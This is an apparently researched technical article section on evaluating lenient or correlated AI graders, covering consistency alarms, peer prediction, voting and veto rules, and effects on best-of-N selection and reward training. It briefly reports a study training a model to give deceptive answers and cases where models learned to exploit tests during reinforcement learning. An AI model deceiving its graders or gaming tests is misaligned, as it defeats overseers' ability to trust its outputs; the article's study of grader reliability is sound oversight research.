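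The example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The two graders are GPT-4 and the combined vote of the benchmark's authors.

| Verdict | Authors | GPT-4 | Smaller count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer better | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Second answer better | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose both graders must be right on at least a share r of the comparisons with each true verdict. GPT-4 called only three ties, so r times the true number of ties can't exceed 3. The same reasoning gives limits of 4 and 10 for the other two verdicts. There are 25 comparisons in total, so adding the three limits gives 25r ≤ 17. The two graders therefore can't both be right more than 68% of the time on every true verdict.

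Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) reports that these counts already trigger the alarm at a standard of 50%, and that the lowest standard that triggers it is about 46%. Both figures are too low. If the answer key had 6 wins for the first answer, 16 for the second and 3 ties, both graders could be right on more than 60% of the comparisons under every verdict. The guarantee of no false alarms is sound in principle, but it holds only if the program checks the answer keys correctly.

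With pass-or-fail verdicts, the same counting shows that two graders can both meet any standard up to 1 minus the difference between their approval rates. If one grader approves everything and the other approves 60%, the alarm goes off for any standard above 60%. If the other approves 94%, the alarm goes off only for standards above 94%, because every output might be valid. The alarm is therefore weakest when most outputs are valid, which is also when a lenient grader is hardest to notice.

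The alarm also can't identify which grader is at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke detector, which can't identify the cause of a fire. In the MT-Bench example, GPT-4 matched the human experts on only one of seven ties, but the counts are consistent with a failure by either grader. When graders agree, the alarm doesn't go off even if they are all wrong. Comparing verdicts on each output helps in some cases, such as when two graders give identical totals but never agree on any single output.

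### Peer prediction

Economists and computer scientists faced a similar problem when paying people for judgments that nobody could check. If workers screening images are paid for agreeing with each other, a worker can earn money by calling every image clean without looking. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to pay the most for honest, careful reports.

The rule in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) rewards agreement on the same task and subtracts the agreement expected anyway. In the version described in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), a worker gains a point for agreeing with a peer on a shared task and loses one if the worker's report on one task matches the peer's report on a different task. Two workers who always answer "clean" gain and lose a point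 every time, so they score zero.

For pass-or-fail graders, the expected peer-prediction score is twice the covariance between the two graders' verdicts. The two good graders from the earlier example would score 0.157 per task when paired with each other and 0.047 when paired with the selective grader. Peer prediction therefore measures the same thing as the spectral methods, but developers can also use its score as a reward in training.

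Scales with more levels need a more careful rule, because a 4 from one grader may make a 5 from another more likely. Shnayder and colleagues calculate a covariance for every pair of possible scores and reward the pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance. Under their rule, no strategy earns more than honest reporting, and any strategy that ignores the task earns less.

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) tested a version for language models on ten kinds of text, including translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each task, they prompted models with about 30 strategies, ranging from faithful work to deliberate distortion and generic, low-effort responses. GPT-4o-mini judged whether two responses came from the same source, and the score was Youden's J for these verdicts.

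The average scores of good-faith and problematic strategies differed by more than half a standard deviation on all ten tasks. When the same model instead judged which response was better, without seeing a reference, the difference was that large on only four. But on peer review, the AUROC for distinguishing a pair of good-faith responses from a pair with one problematic response was only 0.54, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 on the other tasks. Peer review is the task most like grading, so these results only weakly support using this method on graders.

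In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score an answer by how much it helps a second model, the expert, predict a third model's answer. An answer that never varied would not help. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer-prediction scores as the reward. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In separate tests, ordinary AI graders were worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at size ratios above 100. The theory covers a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

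A single grader can also be compared with itself. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) runs the same model repeatedly and checks whether its answers match more often on the same task than on different ones. A grader that always gives the same answer scores zero. The score measures how much the grader's answers reveal about the task, even if that information is unrelated to quality, so a grader that approved every long response and rejected every short one would score well.

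### When the strict grader looks faulty

All the methods that rely on covariances fail when graders share a blind spot. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are valid, and ten of the 20 invalid ones have subtle faults. Three lenient graders approve the valid outputs and the ten with subtle faults, and reject the other ten. A strict grader judges all 100 correctly.

| Measure | Each lenient grader | Strict grader |
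|---|---|---|
| True J | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| J estimated by Dawid–Skene | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Average peer-prediction payment | 0.173 | 0.160 |

The Dawid–Skene model reproduces the verdicts perfectly by labeling 90 outputs valid and counting the strict grader's rejections of ten of them as errors. Checking for independence doesn't help, because the lenient graders' covariances are all 0.09 with each other and all 0.08 with the strict grader, so the products in the four-grader check are equal. The no-knowledge alarm would trigger only for standards above 90%, and it would not show which side was wrong.

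BT-σ and the other models that estimate discrimination from a panel's own scores have the same weakness. Parisi and colleagues show that their weighted vote can withstand a group of graders that pursue a different target, but only if the group is small enough, and here the group is three quarters of the panel.

### Scales with three or more levels

Developers often want to rank the models being graded, which can require less information than measuring the graders. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that pass-or-fail scores can reveal the correct ranking without gold labels, given enough data. One grader is enough if it is better than chance and has the same error rates on every model. A model's measured pass rate is then FPR + J·x, where x is its true pass rate. Because J is positive, the measured rate rises with x, so developers can rank the models without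 knowing FPR or J. If graders treat their own outputs differently, two graders and at least four models are enough.

When the scale has three or more levels, the same assumptions no longer guarantee a ranking. Suppose a grader scores 100 outputs from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 | Mean if the grader is accurate | Mean if a third of true 2s get a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
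| First model | 30, 60, 10 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| Second model | 40, 30, 30 | 1.90 | 2.05 |

The second model is better if the grader is accurate. But if the grader gives a 1 to a third of the outputs that deserve a 2, and is otherwise accurate, the first model is better. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, and scoring more outputs wouldn't show which is correct. Vossler and colleagues show that adding graders doesn't always resolve the ambiguity either.

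The proof shows only that some models can't be ranked. Models with very different score distributions often still can be. The proof also considers only how often each grader gives each score. The Dawid–Skene model also uses which graders agreed on which outputs, but it has to assume that their errors are independent. Vossler and colleagues instead put plausible ranges on the graders' error rates and report how much the ranking changes across those ranges, which is safer when graders are likely to share mistakes.

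### What a few gold labels add

A few gold labels can settle questions that agreement between graders can't, especially if the labels are for outputs on which the graders disagree. The example with the strict grader has ten such outputs. If an expert labels five of them and finds all five invalid, the developer knows that the majority has a blind spot. A random sample would need about 50 labels to include five of these outputs.

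Adding those five labels to the Dawid–Skene model isn't enough to correct it. The model would still give each of the other five disputed outputs about an 85% probability of being valid, because it counts the three lenient graders' approvals as independent evidence. The labels are more useful for testing the independence assumption. Once the assumption fails that test, the developer should estimate each grader's sensitivity and specificity directly from gold labels.

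Disputed outputs can't reveal mistakes that every grader makes, so some labels should go to a random sample of unanimous approvals. If 5% of those approvals are wrong, 59 labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Spot checks also help with peer prediction. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if there is any chance that a trusted person is also reporting on each task, careful and honest work becomes essentially the only stable strategy. This result depends on workers responding to the payments, so a developer would have to use the payments as a training reward, not just to measure existing graders.

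## What does a lenient grader do to a panel's verdict?

The damage depends on how the panel combines its scores. If the panel averages them, a grader that gives every output the same score doesn't change the ranking, provided it scores every output. Majority votes are more vulnerable, because two lenient graders can outvote a sound one.

### Averaging

The table gives the five answers' average scores from graders A, B and C, and then with grader D added. D gives every answer a 5.

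| Gold label | Average of A, B and C | Average of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Adding D raises the panel's overall mean from 3.73 to 4.05 and shrinks the gaps between answers by a quarter, but the order stays the same. A noisy grader does more harm to the ranking. Averaging A's scores with D's leaves all ten pairs in the right order, while averaging A's scores with a noisy grader's 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 reverses two pairs. A grader's influence on the order depends on how much its scores vary, so a grader whose scores are close together has little influence, and a noisy one that uses the whole scale has a lot.

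D does change which answers pass. With a pass mark of 4, A, B and C pass the two answers that deserve it, and adding D makes a third one pass. This has the same effect as lowering the other graders' pass mark to 3.67. In general, adding a grader that always gives 5 to a panel of n others lowers the average those n need to pass an answer from 4 to 4 − 1/n.

The panel can rank answers in the wrong order when graders score different answers. Suppose A and D score the worst answer, and A and B score the second-worst. The averages are 3.0 and 2.5, which puts the worst answer ahead. Subtracting each grader's own mean first fixes this pair but can reverse others. If A and D score the best answer and A and B score the second-best, the adjusted averages are 1.0 and 1.1, so the second-best answer comes out ahead. This happens because D's adjusted score is always zero, which pulls the average of every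 answer it scores towards the middle. Missing scores can cause the same problem even when every grader is supposed to score every answer.

Taking the median, a common defence against outliers, doesn't help much on a small panel. D always gives the highest score or ties for it, so the median of A, B and D is the higher of A's and B's scores, which here always equals B's.

### Majority votes

Suppose a sound grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 votes with two lenient graders, each with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, and their errors are independent. The majority rejects an invalid output in two cases:

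- Both lenient graders reject it: 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.
- The sound grader and exactly one lenient grader reject it: 0.80 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.30.

The panel therefore rejects 36% of invalid outputs, compared with 80% for the sound grader alone. It approves 99% of valid outputs instead of 90%, but J still falls from 0.70 to 0.35.

| Panel of three | Valid outputs approved | Invalid outputs rejected | J |
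|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound graders | 97% | 90% | 0.87 |
| Two sound, one lenient | 98% | 72% | 0.70 |
| One sound, two lenient | 99% | 36% | 0.35 |
| Three lenient graders | 99.5% | 16% | 0.15 |

One lenient grader cancels the benefit of voting, since a panel of two sound graders and one lenient grader has about the same J as a single sound grader. A panel of three lenient graders has a lower J than a single lenient grader, whose J is 0.21. By Condorcet's theorem, majority voting increases the error rate when voters are usually wrong, and these graders accept three quarters of invalid outputs. A majority vote of 15 such graders would reject under 2% of invalid outputs.

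Majority voting gives approvals and rejections equal weight, but a lenient grader's rejections are much more informative than its approvals. The lenient grader is only 1.28 times as likely to approve a valid output as an invalid one (0.96 / 0.75), but 6.25 times as likely to reject an invalid output as a valid one (0.25 / 0.04). For the sound grader, these figures are 4.5 and 8. The lenient grader's gap between the two figures is the argument for a minority veto, which rejects an output when a set number of graders, fewer than half, reject it.

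With one sound and two lenient graders, a one-vote veto rejects 89% of invalid outputs and approves 83% of valid ones, for a J of 0.72. Among 3,700 valid and 300 invalid outputs, it catches 266 of the invalid ones but also rejects 631 valid ones. A majority vote catches only 109 invalid outputs but rejects just 34 valid ones. The veto is worth using only if approving invalid outputs is harmful enough to justify rejecting so many valid ones.

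*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes this trade-off explicit by capping the share of valid solutions that a rule may reject and comparing rules by the share of invalid solutions they reject. A rule that exceeds the cap is replaced by one that passes everything, so it scores zero. With a cap of 10%, the sound grader alone would beat both voting rules in this example, because the veto exceeds the cap and the majority rejects only 36% of invalid outputs.

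Some panels are too strict instead. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied panels that check code, using a set of programs of which 80.4% were correct. Accuracy was negatively correlated with the rejection rate (−0.99), largely because rejecting any program is risky when most are correct. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for this, was also negatively correlated with it (−0.61). The panel rejected 34% of correct programs when the vote was close, compared with 7.5% otherwise, and a veto would have led it to reject more of them.

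### Fourteen graders of programming feedback

Jain and colleagues tested several ways of combining the verdicts of the fourteen graders in their study of feedback on 366 student programs. The graders were models that had also written the comments they judged. Experts labelled the roughly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid.

Most of the graders approved nearly every comment, valid or not. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid comments but approving only 83.8% of the valid ones.

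The aim was to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid. The table gives the maximum error, the largest gap between the estimated shares and the experts' figures. For the regression, this error is averaged over different choices of labelled models.

| Method | Maximum error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 |
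| Four-vote veto, original data | 4.4 |
| Four-vote veto, repaired data | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labelled models | 15.8 |
| Regression, five labelled models | 1.2 |

Much of the veto's advantage comes from how it treats missing verdicts. Formatting errors in the graders' replies left 9.7% of verdicts missing. A missing verdict counted against a comment under the majority rule, which needed eight approvals to accept it, but in its favour under the veto, which needed four rejections to reject it. Favouring the comment is usually right when most comments are valid. Repairing the labels and line numbers reduced the missing share to 3.5% and the veto's lead from about ten points to two. With no missing verdicts, a four-vote veto is the same as requiring eleven approvals.

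The veto missed most invalid comments despite its small maximum error. It rejected 30.9% of them, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and approved 95.5% of the valid ones, which gives it a J of 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had a J of 0.37. The veto's estimates were accurate because its wrong approvals (about 5.2% of all comments) and wrong rejections (about 4.2%) nearly cancelled out. A teacher who used the veto to filter comments would still show students more than two thirds of the invalid ones.

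The regression uses the earlier formula, pass rate = FPR + J·x. From the 196 pass rates that fourteen graders gave fourteen sets of comments, it estimates 42 unknowns: each model's share of valid comments, and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Without labels it performed badly, because it could not distinguish good comments from lenient graders. Jain and colleagues penalised errors in specificity ten times as heavily as errors in sensitivity, which worked best in their tests. With labels for just one model's comments, the regression matched the best vote.

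The 1.2-point figure is not directly comparable with the voting rules' errors. Calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing, so the figure is an average of single errors, while the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six. The regression still did better, because with four or more labelled models, even the worst choice of calibration models gave a lower maximum error than the best voting rule.

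The regression also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model's comments. It worked well on this dataset even though that assumption was false. Only 86.5% of GPT-4's comments were valid, but at its overall error rates the veto would have passed about 91.9% of them. That 5.4-point error is larger than the reported maximum, so the error rates must have differed between models.

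The study covers only one task, and its newest graders date from 2025. The regression needs labels for all the comments from each calibration model, and labelling five models' comments took about 200 person-hours. The veto needs labels too, since the researchers chose the four-vote threshold by comparing results with the experts' verdicts on the same six models.

### Shared errors

If fourteen independent graders each caught 20% of invalid comments, all fourteen would miss about 4% of them. In Jain and colleagues' data, all fourteen missed between 26% and 29%, and no voting rule can catch those comments. A one-vote veto could have caught the rest, but it might also have rejected as many as 42% of the valid comments, because all fourteen graders approved only 58% of them.

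A lenient panel can also catch more invalid comments when its graders tend to agree. If graders with a specificity of 20% judged independently, only about 1% of invalid comments would get the seven rejections needed to block a majority. The real panel's majority vote rejected 19.2%, probably because some faults were obvious to most of the graders.

The effective number of graders summarises how much independent evidence a panel provides:

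n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, n_eff equals n, and if ρ is 1, n_eff is 1. As the panel grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation on the main task was 0.39, so adding similar graders could never raise n_eff above about 2.6.

Asking the same model repeatedly adds very little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built panels from one model's repeated answers and tested them on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairwise comparisons. The correlation between errors in those answers was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth about 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with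 three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairwise comparisons from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

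A higher effective number doesn't necessarily make a panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five smaller open-weight ones to form a panel with an effective number of 3.8. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench comparisons, while three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3%. The order reversed on a set of safety comparisons, where the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three frontier models scored 68.0%. The effective number also doesn't measure leniency, because averaging four independent but equally lenient graders reduces noise without making the panel stricter.

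Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a small difference between systems look conclusive. In one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 comparisons, each with ten votes. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test treated the votes as 1,000 separate observations, but in 52% when it used one observation per comparison. Adding graders to the first test would make a significant result more likely even if they contributed no new information.

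A low average correlation can hide a group of graders with the same weakness. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the reference labels, choosing cases where graders sensitive to answer order strongly supported the response that the reversal made wrong. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the graders appeared more independent, even though more of the panel's majority verdicts were wrong. The experiment was artificial, but it shows why developers need to check which graders fail together, not just the average.

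Agreement is still useful for deciding which verdicts to check. On the main task in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the majority was wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items and 36.9% of split ones. Nine independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Having a person check only the split votes would therefore miss many errors.

### Mixing lenient and strict graders

Averaging cancels out bias only when some graders score too high and others too low. If three graders have biases of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 points, their average score is about 0.07 points too high.

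In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten models' ratings of the sentiment and toxicity of sentences with human ratings. They also formed panels by averaging the scores of three different models, and compared the panels' mean absolute bias with that of single graders.

| Panel of three different models | Reduction in bias, sentiment | Reduction in bias, toxicity |
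|---|---|---|
| Prompts and scales may differ | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Same prompt and scale | 27.9% | 18.6% |

The second grader brought the largest gain, and using more than three helped little. The absolute gains were small because the graders had little bias to begin with. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average bias was 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, and the best panels removed about 0.03 and 0.06 points.

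Graders with similar accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. In the same study, the ten models checked answers to 600 difficult exam questions against reference answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 94.1% accurate and GPT-5.6 Terra was 95.6%, but 97% of Gemini's errors were wrong approvals, compared with 41% of GPT's. If a panel combined the two, its errors would be less one-sided than Gemini's. However, most of the verdicts the study treated as correct came from agreement among the graders, so the study would miss errors that nearly all of them shared.

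Current graders can differ in severity even on narrow factual checks. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), three models checked whether answers about business documents contained particular claims, and the majority vote was the final verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%.

The majority almost always matched GPT-5.4. The study reports that Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.0% of claims, GPT and Gemini on 14.0%, and Claude and GPT on 11.1%. Every split vote produces two disagreeing pairs, so the vote was split on half the sum of these rates, or 23.6% of claims. GPT was in the majority whenever Claude and Gemini disagreed, so it was outvoted on only about 1.6% of claims (23.6% minus 22.0%), compared with 9.6% for Claude and 12.5% for Gemini.

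Shaik and colleagues conclude that the benchmark needs all three graders, because removing one leaves many ties. But these figures show that GPT-5.4 alone would have given nearly the same results. The panel did keep the most lenient and strictest graders from determining the score, but this protection depends on who else is on the panel. If a grader that approved everything replaced Gemini, a claim would pass whenever Claude or GPT approved it, and the pass rate would rise from about 54% to 64% without any change in the answers.

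### Weighting the graders

Giving better graders more weight can favour lenient ones if the weights are based on accuracy. In the example with one sound and two lenient graders, this would happen if 92.5% of outputs were valid, because the lenient graders would each be 90.7% accurate and the sound grader 89.3%. Weights based on J would be 0.70 for the sound grader and 0.21 for each lenient one, so the sound grader would outvote the other two together. The panel's J would return to 0.70, but only because the lenient graders no longer affected the verdict.

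The best possible rule weights each grader's approvals and rejections separately. If valid and invalid outputs are equally common, that rule is the one-vote veto, with a J of 0.72. The two lenient graders therefore add only 0.02 to the sound grader's J. Finding these weights requires either gold labels or a method that infers error rates from agreement between graders, which risks rewarding shared mistakes.

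Weighting graders' votes doesn't fix the errors they share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the majority was 72.0% accurate on the main task, while independent graders with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting graders by accuracy raised the figure to 72.2%, and the Dawid–Skene model lowered it to 70.7%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. Removing one grader was often more effective. Six of the nine removals improved accuracy on the main task, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro added 1.3 points.

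A grader may also be reliable on some outputs and lenient on others, which fixed weights don't account for. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, chose graders separately for each output. For each of ten models, they trained a classifier to predict whether the model's score would be close to a human's, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic. The system then selected the models with the highest predicted reliability and averaged their scores, weighted by those predictions.

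The gains were clear when graders judged whether answers were supported by retrieved documents. The plain average of all ten graders had a Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, of 0.58 with human ratings. The best single grader reached 0.63, weights from a regression on human scores reached 0.65, and choosing graders for each output reached 0.68. The table gives the same measure for judging whether answers were complete, on three datasets.

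| Method | ALCE | ASQA | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, all ten graders | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Equal weights, best graders only | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Weights from a regression | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Weights from past agreement with humans | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Best single grader for that dataset | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Graders chosen per output | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

In this study, both kinds of fixed weights did worse than equal weights on every dataset. One likely reason is that the researchers estimated the weights from all three datasets together, although the best grader was different for each. Choosing graders separately for each output did best, but on QASPER it beat the best single grader by much less than the variation between repeated runs.

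The system also learned to avoid a grader where it was lenient. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave long answers the top score even when the documents did not support them, and the system selected it least often for such answers. On short answers, which were usually either fully supported or badly unsupported, Gemini performed about as well as the other graders.

This approach has the same weakness as accuracy if most outputs are good. A grader that always gave the top score would usually be close to the human score, so the classifier would learn to classify it as reliable. The classifier also needs many human labels, and Li and colleagues found that it transferred only partly to new subjects.

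With fewer labels, a developer can compare a few simple voting rules instead of training a classifier for each grader. Hossain and colleagues trained a selector to choose among four rules using 100 labelled examples from each new dataset. On eight sets of factual claims, it chose the plain majority every time. No single rule was best in all their experiments, so they recommend using trusted examples to choose one before applying it to new data.

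## How do weak graders distort automated oversight?

Developers use graders' verdicts to choose which output to submit, which examples to train on, what to reward in training and whether a model is safe enough to release. Experiments have measured how weak graders affect output selection and reward-based training. Most of the evidence that they distort data filtering and release decisions is inferred from their error rates.

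### Choosing among candidate outputs

If a share x of the candidates is valid, the share of approved candidates that are valid is

c = x·TPR / (x·TPR + (1 − x)·FPR)

Suppose 10% of candidates are valid. The lenient grader, with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, approves 9.6 valid and 67.5 invalid candidates out of every 100, so only 12% of its approvals are valid. The sound grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, approves 9 valid and 18 invalid ones, so 33% of its approvals are valid. Raising the lenient grader's sensitivity to 1 would increase its share of valid approvals only to 13%, because the low share comes almost entirely from approving invalid candidates.

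Generating more candidates doesn't remove this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of a system that draws N candidates, submits a random approved one and fails if the grader approves none. If all tasks are equally hard, it is

success = c × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the share of candidates that the grader approves.

| Candidates drawn | At least one is valid | Submits a valid one, sound grader | Submits a valid one, lenient grader |
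|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 24% | 12% |
| 16 | 81% | 33% | 12% |
| 64 | over 99% | 33% | 12% |

Real AI graders can be almost as lenient. Iyengar analysed eight graders' verdicts on solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. On average, the graders approved 93% of the correct solutions and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the wrong solutions got past at least six of the eight, so adding votes hardly helped. About 78% of the candidate solutions were correct, and using these graders to select among them raised the success rate only to about 81%. Choosing the candidate with the highest combined score from a larger set of graders and reward models reached 86% to 93%.

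A strict grader can also do harm if there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, an AI grader with a fixed threshold cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the system had only one candidate repair, because it rejected correct ones. With two candidates, a lenient threshold worked best, and with four or more, a stricter one did.

The same limit applies to unit tests that miss bugs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models retry programming problems until a program passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried. When they also penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often under ten, and zero for some weak models. Problems that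 take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

A grader's specificity also depends on which model it is grading. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna 7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Approved programs from a strong model can still be more reliable, because the model writes fewer wrong ones. If a model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 5% of its approved programs are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 12%.

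*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which an AI grader's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it graded got stronger. A developer who measured specificity on last year's model may therefore be relying on a much more lenient grader than that measurement indicates.

With graded scores, the problem comes from ties for the top score. If a system submits the highest-scoring of the five answers and breaks ties at random, it submits the best answer when it uses grader A's scores. Graders B and C each give two answers a 5, so the average quality of the submitted answer falls to 4.5. With grader D's scores, the average is 3.0, no better than choosing at random.

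In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a grader on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. Two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

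GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Many developers would accept the overall figure, but it mostly reflects differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 could tell many of the tied answers apart when it compared them directly. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

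### Filtering training data

Developers often generate many solutions, keep the ones a grader approves, and train a model on them. The formula for c then gives the share of the training solutions that are valid.

| Valid before filtering | Valid after the lenient grader | Valid after the sound grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 33% |
| 50% | 56% | 82% |
| 92.5% | 94% | 98% |

Filtering matters most on hard tasks, where few solutions are valid, but on those tasks a lenient grader leaves the data almost unchanged. Stroebl and colleagues argue that accepting invalid solutions would limit what models can learn from filtered data, but they did not test this.

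One experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe suggests that even a few bad examples can matter. Researchers trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which had passed by exploiting the tests. In later reinforcement learning, two of the six began exploiting the tests within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the examples by true correctness removed the effect. However, the numbers are small. Two of eight models that never saw the examples also learned to exploit the tests, although their real performance only stalled.

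### Equal scores and lost learning signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training promotes or suppresses it, is

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

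In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the five answers formed one group, the four graders would produce these advantages.

| Grader | Advantages, from the worst answer to the best |
|---|---|
| A | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 |
| B | −1.54, −0.69, 0.17, 1.03, 1.03 |
| C | −0.82, −0.82, −0.82, 1.22, 1.22 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

D's scores all equal their mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Subtracting the mean removes uniform leniency, and dividing by the standard deviation removes uniform compression, but neither step can separate tied answers. The division can also magnify a chance difference. If a grader gives four answers a 4 and one a 5, the answer with the 5 gets an advantage of 2.0, whether or not it is better.

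Gupta and Joshi note that even a perfect grader often gives every answer in a group the same score. If 92.5% of answers are valid and each group has eight answers, a perfect grader gives all eight the same verdict in 54% of groups, and the lenient grader does so in 63%. The share of tied groups is therefore a poor measure of a grader unless we know how many of those ties a perfect grader would also produce.

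The same algebra applies when the grader supplies only part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to write plans for another model to carry out, and rewards both the result and the quality of the reasoning. It proves that a constant quality score doesn't affect the ranking within a group, and concludes that a prompted AI grader whose scores barely vary is a weak substitute for a trained one. Averaging many criteria into one score can also narrow the differences between answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), the score variance within groups of 16 answers was 0.10 for the weighted total of all criteria and 0.17 for accuracy alone.

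Finer scores don't reliably produce better models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using a grader that either marked each rubric criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight training settings and gave a better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. That overall result is weak evidence for ratings, since they would do at least that well about 23% of the time if each comparison were a coin flip. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings gave a better model in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made that grader's individual verdicts less accurate.

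### Accurate rewards that vary too little

A reward model is trained to score outputs for reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variance in a reward model's scores slows learning, even if the model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower limit proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that limit.

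To test this, they trained the language model Pythia 2.8B with each of six reward models and used another, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. Five were ordinary reward models with variances between 0.31 and 0.63, which ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own outputs correctly. The sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed its scores, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training with it raised true quality significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the researchers built the most accurate model to have the lowest variance. With longer training, the advantage of the inaccurate reward models faded, and true quality sometimes fell.

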